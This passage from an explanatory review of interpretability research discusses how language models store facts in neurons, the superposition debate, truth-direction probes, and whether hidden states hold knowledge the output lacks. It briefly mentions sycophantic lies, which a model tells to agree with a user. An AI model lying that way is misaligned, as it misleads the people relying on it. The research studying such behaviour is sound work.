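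The neurons involved generally represented concepts related to the fact. This makes sense if each path adds different information. For John the Ripper, one group of neurons might add concepts related to passwords, another might add hacking tools, and the "John" neuron would add the name. Each of these neurons is useful for many other facts, so the model doesn't need a separate neuron for this one. A fact can therefore be spread across many neurons and still be readable.

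The number of neurons involved can be small. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found small sets of neurons that carry out a step such as getting from a city to its state. Changing these neurons' activations changed the model's answer. The paper also found that researchers can explain a model's behaviour with about as few neurons as sparse autoencoder features. A main argument for training autoencoders had been that explanations would need fewer features than neurons.

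### More concepts than neurons

A neuron that responds to several unrelated things is called polysemantic. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Anthropic, 2023) reports that one neuron in a one-layer language model responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

The usual explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own combination of neurons. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* illustrates this with two neurons that represent five concepts.

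We can treat the two activations as coordinates and place the concepts at the corners of a pentagon, 72 degrees apart. If only the first concept is active, its direction scores 1 and its two neighbours score cos 72°, or 0.31, so the active concept is easy to identify. But if the first and third concepts are active together, their sum points exactly in the direction of the second. The second then scores 0.62, while the two active concepts score only 0.19 each. Superposition therefore works best when few concepts are active at once.

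Small networks learn to store more features than they have neurons. Astral Codex Ten describes an experiment in which Anthropic's researchers trained a network with 30 neurons to remember 400 features. A space with many dimensions has much more room for nearly perpendicular directions than a two-dimensional one, so the confusion between features is less severe than in the two-dimensional pentagon.

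However, the post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out that polysemantic neurons don't prove superposition. For example, two neurons could represent two concepts as (1, 1) and (1, −1). This isn't superposition, because the directions are perpendicular and there are no more concepts than neurons. The first neuron still responds equally to both concepts because neither direction lines up with a single neuron.

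### The case for clean neurons

In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of Goodfire argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers had misread the evidence for superposition. Cammarata starts with the image model InceptionV1, which supplied the best-known early examples. One of its neurons responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, and almost none of the neurons in its last layer made sense.

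Cammarata retrained the model with architectural changes that researchers had since developed to help deep layers learn. The size of the model and the training data stayed the same, but 99–100% of the neurons in the last layer became easy to interpret. This improvement would be hard to explain if the original network had mixed concepts because it had too few neurons.

Cammarata tested superposition more directly by comparing versions of a network that differed in size by a factor of up to 300. The smaller networks had broader neurons. One neuron in a small network might respond to all cars, for example, while a large network has separate neurons for different kinds of car. Superposition suggests instead that each neuron in a smaller network should combine more unrelated concepts.

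Cammarata also reexamined a circuit that he and a colleague had presented as the main example of superposition. A car feature seemed to spread into a set of dog neurons, as if the network were storing it there for later layers to recover. According to Cammarata, no later neurons read that combination, and nobody has published a second circuit of the same kind.

A neuron's inputs can seem unrelated to someone who sees only the final neuron, but it may have come to detect them step by step. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Cammarata calls this process recursive generalization.

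Each neuron in the language model Qwen3-32B has two poles, the positive and negative signs of its activation. Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of these poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. These figures come from preliminary checks and depend on what counts as one job and whether weak activations count. For example, a neuron for the *Titanic* also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines.

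*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested descriptions of neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model in which a router sends each token to a few of many small MLPs. Given a neuron's description, a second model could distinguish texts that activate the neuron from random texts 95% of the time. This test is fairly easy, because random texts are usually about something else.

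A harder test was to use the descriptions to write text that would activate the neuron more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. This worked, which would be unlikely if the descriptions had missed what the neuron responds to. Tigges and colleagues also found that switching off the weakest 92.2% of the activations in the experts raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9%. They accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

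### What the clean neurons leave unexplained

A low percentage of active neurons can still be a large number. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) tested 23 open models, allowing the same 2.9% rise in error. The smallest Gemma 3 model needed 37.9% of its neurons on each token and the largest needed 21.5%, but the number needed rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. Even if each neuron can be described briefly, an explanation of a single prediction may therefore still be long.

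Some of the apparent tidiness may also come from the way the router sorts tokens. In two mixture-of-experts models, neurons looked much more selective on the tokens the router sent them, but they looked almost as selective when a simple clustering method sorted the tokens instead. inneratom-ai has not yet run this check on the model that Tigges and colleagues studied.

The best argument that superposition still matters is that far more neurons write to the residual stream than it has dimensions. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers with 14,336 neurons each, about 459,000 in total, and its residual stream has 4,096 dimensions. At most 4,096 of the neurons' output vectors can be perpendicular to each other, so their outputs would have to overlap even if every neuron had exactly one meaning.

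We can estimate how much neurons' output vectors interfere with each other if they point in random directions. In 4,096 dimensions, the cosine between two random vectors is typically about 1/64. If 1,000 other neurons each add a vector of length 1, their combined effect along any given direction is typically √1,000/64, or about 0.5. A later layer that reads the output of one neuron, also of length 1, would therefore pick up noise about half as large as the signal. Training presumably makes the vectors overlap less than random ones would, but it can't remove all the overlap.

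In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) study the connections that arise when one component writes along a direction that another happens to read. The weights seem to link the two components, but the link is useless or harmful. Anthropic's researchers had earlier found many connections in Claude 3.5 Haiku between features that were never active together in millions of tokens. That suggests interference, but the evidence relies on learned features, which Cammarata thinks researchers may not need. Turner and colleagues therefore trained a one-layer transformer in which they could measure how much each connection affects the output and whether it helps.

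Part of the dispute is about what counts as a single meaning. *Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity*, a paper from the 2026 machine learning conference ICML, lists five criteria for saying that a unit has one. Two of them are that the unit fires on a coherent set of inputs and that it plays a single causal role. The "John" neuron fails the first if password crackers and Gospels count as unrelated, but it seems to pass the second, so a critic and a defender of clean neurons could both cite it.

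There is now fairly strong evidence against arbitrary mixing within neurons, at least for their strongest activations. There is much less evidence against superposition in the residual stream, where the number of dimensions limits how many features can have orthogonal directions.

### Where each view puts a fact

If a model mixes concepts arbitrarily, the link between the fourth Gospel and John could be spread across neurons that have nothing to do with either. Researchers couldn't find the link by examining neurons one at a time, and would first have to identify the right combinations, for instance with a sparse autoencoder. Editing the weights behind one fact could also damage unrelated facts that use the same neurons.

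If neurons are mostly clean, the fact is stored in the connections between readable parts. The vector of the "John" neuron doesn't contain the fact that John wrote the Gospel, because the same vector also helps the model name a password cracker. The weights that make the neuron fire after a question about the fourth Gospel are more specific to the fact, and so is the set of other neurons that fire with it. Changing the neuron's vector would affect every answer that uses "John", while changing when it fires could affect just one answer.

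On either view, the enriched hidden state at a name is a temporary copy of information in the weights. Some of that information may be in the embeddings rather than the MLPs, if pretrained models use the geometric memory found in the graph experiments.

The difference between blocking a fact and erasing it matters for unlearning, which aims to remove dangerous knowledge from a model. Shone and Dunlap examined public models that other researchers had trained to forget material about cyberattacks. Most of the methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. Because a model has several paths to each fact, it can stop giving an answer while its weights still contain much of what it needs to produce that answer.

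Researchers could compare the two views by switching off the neurons behind a single fact and recording which other facts the model gets wrong. Errors scattered across unrelated topics would support arbitrary mixing. If the neurons are clean, the errors should mainly involve facts that share a concept with the first, such as those whose answer is also "John".

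## Whether hidden states know more than the answer says

A probe on a model's hidden states sometimes picks out the right answer to a question that the model gets wrong. Some researchers conclude from this that models know more than they express. To support this conclusion, the probe has to find information that isn't already available from the model's output scores, the wording of the answer or the hidden states of other models.

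### Truth directions

A truth direction is a direction in latent space that separates true statements from false ones. In 2023, Marks and Tegmark reported that probes trained on one set of statements also worked on others, and that changing hidden states could make a model treat false statements as true. These results suggested that models have a single, general representation of truth.

Studies of this question usually report the AUC, the chance that a method scores a randomly chosen correct answer above a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, 1 is perfect, and 0 means every wrong answer scored above every correct one.

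In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) let four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters answer questions freely, then trained linear probes to predict whether each answer was right. The probes' performance depended on which token they used. In "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city", only "Hartford" determines whether the answer is correct. For Mistral-7B-Instruct on trivia questions, moving the probe from the last token of the response to the last token of the answer itself raised the AUC from 0.71 to 0.85. The best score computed from the model's outputs had an AUC of 0.75. For Llama 3 8B Instruct, the probe's lead was smaller, at 0.83 against 0.79.

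Orgad and colleagues found that a probe trained on one dataset worked on another only if both required similar skills, such as recalling facts. When the skills differed, the probe did no better than scores based on output probabilities. They conclude that models encode several distinct notions of truth.

Transfer also depends on the layer. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) describes probes that separated simple true and false statements almost perfectly from layer 4 onwards. In layers 4–10, the same probes had an AUC of about 0 on negated statements, so they labelled nearly all of them the wrong way round. In the middle layers, they worked on both kinds of statement.

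An invented example shows how this could happen. Suppose the first coordinate of a hidden state encodes truth, and the second encodes whether the city and the country belong together:

| Statement | Truth | Hidden state |
|---|---|---|
| Paris is the capital of France | True | (1, 3) |
| Rome is the capital of France | False | (−1, −3) |
| Rome is not the capital of France | True | (1, −3) |
| Paris is not the capital of France | False | (−1, 3) |

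A probe trained on the first two statements uses the direction (1, 3). It gives the true negated statement a score of 1 − 9 = −8 and the false one a score of 8, so it gets both wrong. A probe trained on all four statements uses the direction (1, 0) and gets them all right. A probe can therefore fail on new data even if the model has a general truth direction.

*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) found that in Llama-3.3-70B, probes trained on one of five kinds of truth worked on the others but missed sycophantic lies, which a model tells to agree with the user. Training on all the datasets produced a direction that worked on all of them. Probes transferred to sycophantic lies much better in base models, which haven't yet been trained to act as chatbots. However, *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs* (2026) reports that other studies found paraphrases and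 typing errors can make probes less reliable, and that researchers still disagree about whether correctness lies along one direction or several.

### A definition of hidden knowledge

A probe that recognises wrong answers may only detect that the model is unsure, without identifying the right answer. Gekhman and colleagues therefore compare different answers to the same question. They define a model's knowledge of a fact as:

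K = (pairs in which the correct answer scores higher) / (all pairs of one correct and one wrong answer)

K depends on how we score the answers. External scores use only the model's output probabilities, while internal scores can use its hidden states. A model has hidden knowledge if an internal score gives a higher K than every external one.

For example, take the question "Which city is the Louvre in?" with these made-up scores:

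| Answer | Correct? | Probe | Output probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | Yes | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| The city of Paris | Yes | 0.60 | 0.01 |
| Lyon | No | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| London | No | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Rome | No | 0.10 | 0.02 |

Pairing each of the two correct answers with each of the three wrong ones gives six pairs. The probe ranks five of them correctly, failing only on "The city of Paris" against "Lyon", so the internal K is 5/6, or 0.83. By output probability, "Paris" ranks above all three wrong answers and "The city of Paris" ranks above none, so the external K is 3/6, or 0.5, and the internal K is 67% higher.

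In this example, the output does badly only because "The city of Paris" is an unusual way to answer. Gekhman and colleagues reduced this problem by showing the model each answer, asking whether it was correct, and using the probability of "True" as another external score. This score beat the other external ones in every test.

"Inside-Out: Hidden Factual Knowledge in LLMs" tested Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B on about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. Each model generated 1,000 answers per question, and another language model judged which were correct. The study then measured K, the share of pairs of correct and incorrect answers in which the correct one scored higher. Scores from a linear probe on the model's hidden states, trained on separate questions, gave a higher K than the best score based on output probabilities in all 12 combinations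 of model and question type, by 40% on average. The average gap was 57% for Gemma but only 14% for Llama, so the amount of hidden knowledge seems to vary widely between models.

One question was which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus made by Volvo Buses. BMW makes an engine that is also called the B58, and Gemma gave "BMW" a probability of 76% and "Volvo" about 1%. When prompted to check the answers, it gave "Volvo Buses" and "BMW Group" the same score. The probe gave "Volvo Buses" only a 47% chance of being right, but it still had a perfect K because it ranked both correct answers above all four wrong ones.

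### Answers that never appear

For 56% of the questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong. A correct answer with a probability of 0.3% has only about a 5% chance of never appearing in 1,000 samples, so many of the missing correct answers must have been very unlikely.

When the correct answer in the dataset was missing from the samples, Gekhman and colleagues added it. For 9% of the questions, the probe then ranked it above every wrong answer, although the model had never produced it. The share fell to 7.2% under a stricter count, which required that no correct answer had appeared in any wording and that the added answer had a probability below 1%.

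The added answer was the only candidate the model hadn't produced, so the probe might have responded to something unusual about it. The probe's training should have made this less likely, because its examples of correct answers were ones the model gave as its first choice. Adding equally unlikely wrong answers as well would be a stronger control.

This limits how much users could gain from such a probe. The models' usual answers were right 21.2% of the time. Choosing the answer the probe scored highest among the 1,000 samples raised this to 23.7%. It would have reached 32.0% if the correct answer had always been among the candidates, but for many questions it never appeared in the samples.

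### A model that always says yes

In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) argue that much of what researchers call hidden knowledge is already in the model's output scores. They gave Qwen3-0.6B 600 sets of premises, each with one conclusion that followed and one that didn't, usually because of a single edit such as an added "not". The model had to answer YES or NO to whether each conclusion followed.

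The model answered YES all 1,200 times, so its accuracy was 50%, yet a linear probe on its hidden states had an AUC of 0.96. The 600 problems used 30 different proof structures, and every test of the probe used a structure missing from the probe's training data.

They then looked at the model's margin, which is the score of YES minus the score of NO. If h is the final hidden state and w is a token's vector in the unembedding table, then:

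margin = (w_YES − w_NO) · h

The model answers YES when the margin is above 0. The margin was usually higher for valid conclusions than for invalid ones, and on its own, without any training, it separated the two with an AUC of 0.89. But it was positive for all 1,200 conclusions, averaging 4.6 standard deviations above zero, so the model answered YES to every one.

Suppose three valid conclusions have margins of 3.5, 3.2 and 2.8, and three invalid ones have margins of 3.0, 2.6 and 2.4. The model outputs YES for all six and gets half of them right. But the valid conclusion has the higher margin in eight of the nine pairs, which gives an AUC of 0.89. If we move the threshold from 0 to 2.7, five of the six answers are right.

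Villuri and colleagues did the same with the real margins, choosing the threshold on 29 proof structures and testing it on the remaining one. Accuracy rose from 50% to 81%. Setting the threshold at the median margin worked just as well and required knowing only that half the conclusions were valid. Adding four worked examples to the prompt also raised accuracy to about 81%. The examples moved the average margin almost exactly to zero but left the order of the conclusions largely the same, so they seem to have helped mainly by correcting the threshold.

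Larger models have less to correct:

| Measure | Qwen3-0.6B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of written answers | 50.0% | 93.2% | 84.8% |
| Accuracy of margin with fitted threshold | 81.0% | 92.7% | 94.2% |
| AUC of margin | 0.887 | 0.979 | 0.980 |
| AUC of probe | 0.964 | 0.989 | 0.989 |

The 8B model's written answers were worse than the 4B model's because 113 of them contained neither YES nor NO. The 8B model's margin was still accurate, so it had failed to follow the format.

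The threshold also explained much of the effect of changing the prompt. Across 90 combinations of model, wording, answer labels and order of options, accuracy was lower when the average margin was further from zero (rank correlation −0.93). The base version of the 0.6B model had a similar bias towards YES, so training on human preferences didn't create it.

### Miscalibrated, concealed or absent

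When a model's answers are no better than chance, Villuri and colleagues distinguish three possible situations by comparing the margin with a probe:

| Situation | AUC of margin | AUC of probe | Possible repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miscalibrated | High | High | Move the threshold |
| Concealed | About 0.5 | High | Read the hidden states |
| Absent | Low | Low | None from the same hidden states |

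The 0.6B model's judgement was mostly miscalibrated, and a small part of it was concealed. Some failures fit none of these situations. When the 4B model had to answer with arbitrary letters instead of words like YES and NO, its margin had an AUC of 0.03 in one version of the prompt. It had apparently distinguished valid conclusions from invalid ones but swapped the letters, which no change of threshold can fix.

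A probe can also score well because false conclusions sound odd. Villuri and colleagues checked this by removing the premises, which should make it impossible to tell what follows from them. The AUC fell only from 0.96 to 0.82. For negated conclusions, it was 0.93 without premises. When false conclusions kept the same words but swapped the roles of two things, removing the premises lowered the AUC from 0.92 to 0.59. The model therefore checks conclusions against premises, but less well than the overall score of 0.96 suggests.

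One maze task was designed to remove such clues. An ant followed instructions such as "move 3 units left", and the model judged a statement about the ant's final position. Each false position was the true endpoint of another path, so telling true statements from false ones required working out the route. A probe that saw only the stated position had an AUC of exactly 0.50.

The 0.6B model again answered YES every time. On paths of four to six steps, the margin's AUC was 0.54 and the probe's was 0.58, so there was little hidden knowledge to recover. This shows that the method doesn't find it everywhere. On paths of two or three steps, the margin's AUC was 0.59 and the probe's was 0.70.

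The results on these short paths fit less well with the view that the output already contains almost everything. The probe was 0.20 above chance and the margin only 0.09, so the margin captured less than half of the probe's advantage over guessing. In the logic task, it captured more than four fifths. The share missing from the margin was larger in the task with better control over surface clues, although the model could barely do that task.

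### Clues in the answer's wording

A written answer gives a probe many more clues to its correctness than a YES or NO. When Villuri and colleagues asked models to write out the conclusions, ten features of the visible text, such as its length and format, predicted correctness better than hidden states did. Two stronger language models labelled the 4B model's answers, and on new problems the text features predicted those labels with an AUC of 0.95, compared with 0.82 for the hidden states. The models often failed by writing fragments, which are easy to recognise without access to the network.

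The labelling method mattered too. When the researchers marked answers correct for containing the right keywords, the probe seemed as good as the text features, at 0.86 against 0.87. But keywords are part of the visible text, so a probe can predict these labels without detecting whether the answer is right. Fragments are a less likely explanation for Gekhman and colleagues' results, because their answers were mostly short names, but they didn't report how well the answer text alone would do.

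How researchers score the model's output also matters. Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Correctness Is a Direction*, averaged the differences between the hidden states for right and wrong answers to 50 questions. Using the resulting direction to select answers in Llama-3.1-8B gave 59% accuracy on the science questions in the ARC-Challenge benchmark, compared with 46% for the model's output. On TruthfulQA, a benchmark of common misconceptions, the direction was more accurate than the output by 38 to 52 percentage points across five models.

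The output may have done so badly partly because of how the researchers scored it. They measured the probability of each answer's words after the question, without showing the model the other options. An answer can have a low probability because of its wording, as with "The city of Paris". Showing the model all the options with letters and having it choose only a letter avoids this problem.

A direction that outperforms the probability of an answer's words is therefore weak evidence that the hidden states contain information the output lacks. A fairer test would compare the direction with the model's choice among lettered options. On TruthfulQA, the direction may also have picked up the style of correct answers, perhaps because they are often more cautious than the wrong ones. Building a direction from the answers without the questions would test this.

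The science direction was less useful on other tasks. In the three smallest models, it beat the output on TruthfulQA by only 5 to 13 points, compared with 38 to 45 for a direction built from TruthfulQA. The directions for science questions and TruthfulQA were nearly perpendicular in most of the models, which fits Orgad and colleagues' finding that probes transfer poorly between skills. When Armstrong and colleagues used the science direction to choose among a model's own answers to trivia questions, accuracy didn't improve (35.3% against 36.0%).

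### Would another model's hidden states do as well?

Some questions are hard for every model, so a probe that recognises them can predict a model's mistakes without learning anything specific to that model. *Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Ein-Dor and colleagues, 2026) tested this by predicting one model's mistakes from another model's hidden states.

The experiments used Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B. The probes were given only a model's hidden state at the end of the question, before any answer, and had to predict whether the same model or a different one would answer correctly. On the full test sets, a model's own states had no consistent advantage over other models' states in predicting whether it would be right. Gemma's states were often the best for predicting the other models' mistakes.

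This comparison can hide a real difference, because the models were right or wrong together on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematics problems. The researchers therefore looked separately at questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. On factual questions, each model's own states did better than the other models' states. The advantage was near zero in the early layers, became reliable about 25–40% of the way through the layers, and then grew. This fits the account in which a model retrieves facts about a name over many layers. There was no such advantage in mathematics at any depth.

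The factual advantage was small, about 5% of the gap between the other model's AUC and a perfect score. In a later comparison that added the larger Qwen-3-32B, Gemma's own states beat the others by 0.034 AUC on trivia questions, or 6.8% of the corresponding gap, which implies an AUC of only about 0.53 for Gemma's own states and 0.50 for the best alternative. At the best layer, the difference was 0.081.

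Choosing only questions on which the models disagree also puts the other model's probe at a disadvantage. If Llama's states contain any sign of whether Llama will be right, a probe that uses that sign to predict Gemma's success will be pushed toward the wrong prediction on every one of these questions. This makes the size of the difference hard to interpret, though the difference still suggests that models have some private information about what they can recall.

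*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) gives another reason to control for question difficulty. In comparisons across questions, hidden states from early in a model's reasoning added little to a measure of difficulty, but they could still help distinguish right from wrong answers to the same question. Gekhman and colleagues' K also compares answers to the same question, so difficulty alone can't explain their gap.

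### Recall is not the same as truth

A model can recall a strong association and still give a wrong answer. If it completes "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with "Chicago", it is using a real association between Obama and Chicago. This is different from guessing "Portland" for a person it has no information about.

Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, separated two kinds of error. They gave 12,293 prompts about Wikidata facts to Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B. For each wrong answer, they blocked attention to the subject's name and measured how much the output probabilities changed. If the change was larger than the average for correct answers, they called the error associated, because the model had relied heavily on the name. They called the other errors unassociated.

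They then trained separate probes to distinguish each kind of error from correct answers. For Llama, the AUCs were:

| Method | Associated errors | Unassociated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden state at the subject | 0.65 | 0.91 |
| Attention to the subject | 0.58 | 0.92 |
| Hidden state at the last token | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 |

The probes detected guesses well but false associations poorly, and the geometry of the hidden states suggests why. At layer 25, last-token hidden states for correct answers had an average cosine similarity of about 0.2 with each other, and the average for false associations was about the same. Hidden states for guesses were more alike, at about 0.5, probably because they contained less information about the particular subject. Cheang and colleagues conclude that hidden states mainly reflect whether a model is recalling something,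 not whether the answer is true.

Correct answers and associated errors are similar partly by definition, since the researchers selected errors that depended on the name as strongly as correct answers do. Changing the hidden states directly, without blocking attention, also affected both groups in similar ways, and this evidence depends less on the definition. But the probe at the last token used only the final layer and had no access to the answer. Orgad and colleagues got their best results from middle and later layers at the answer itself, so a probe there might find more.

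Associated errors, which probes often miss, made up only 16% of Llama's errors, so a detector of guesses would still catch most mistakes. But for the most famous subjects, measured by Wikipedia readership, 14% of answers were associated errors and 34% were unassociated errors, so associated errors made up nearly a third of the mistakes.

The same difference appeared when the researchers trained Llama to refuse questions it would get wrong. After training on unassociated errors, it refused 82% of new questions that led to such errors, but also 29.5% of questions it would have answered correctly. After training on associated errors, it refused only 33% of new questions that led to associated errors.

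*Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) reports similar results in five other models. Probes separated answerable from unanswerable questions with an AUC of 0.97–0.99, but separated the models' right answers from their wrong ones with an AUC of only 0.58–0.88. When a direction was trained to separate correctly answered questions from unanswerable ones, wrongly answered questions fell on the same side as correctly answered ones. A probe on that direction would therefore miss a confident mistake.

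### How much of the gap survives

For yes-or-no questions, most of the gap between the probe's accuracy and the model's disappears once we adjust the threshold between yes and no. In the logic task, the probe on the 0.6B model was right 89.8% of the time, almost 40 points more than the model's answers. Moving the threshold recovered 31 of those points. In the 4B model, the probe was right 95.0% of the time and the model's answers 93.2%, a gap of only 1.8 points.

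This correction doesn't explain Gekhman and colleagues' results. Adding the same amount to every answer's score leaves the answers in the same order, so a new threshold can't change K. Gekhman and colleagues' external scores also included the model's own judgement of each answer, which is close to Villuri and colleagues' margin. The average gap of 40% therefore remains under a fair reading of the output, at least in those three models.

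The gap has not yet passed the other tests. Researchers could train the same probe on the answers without the questions, or on the hidden states of a different model reading the same questions and answers. If either probe did as well, the gap would reflect plausible wording or knowledge that many models share, rather than something this model knows but doesn't say. Results also vary between Llama and Gemma, which is another reason to be cautious about a general figure.

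The evidence supports a limited form of hidden knowledge about facts. Some models can rank a right answer above wrong ones internally even when they would almost never produce it. The gap between this internal knowledge and the model's answers is small in simple yes-or-no tasks, and hidden states don't reliably reveal errors that come from a strong but false association. Researchers would have to intervene on the hidden states to test whether the model uses the information that probes find in them.
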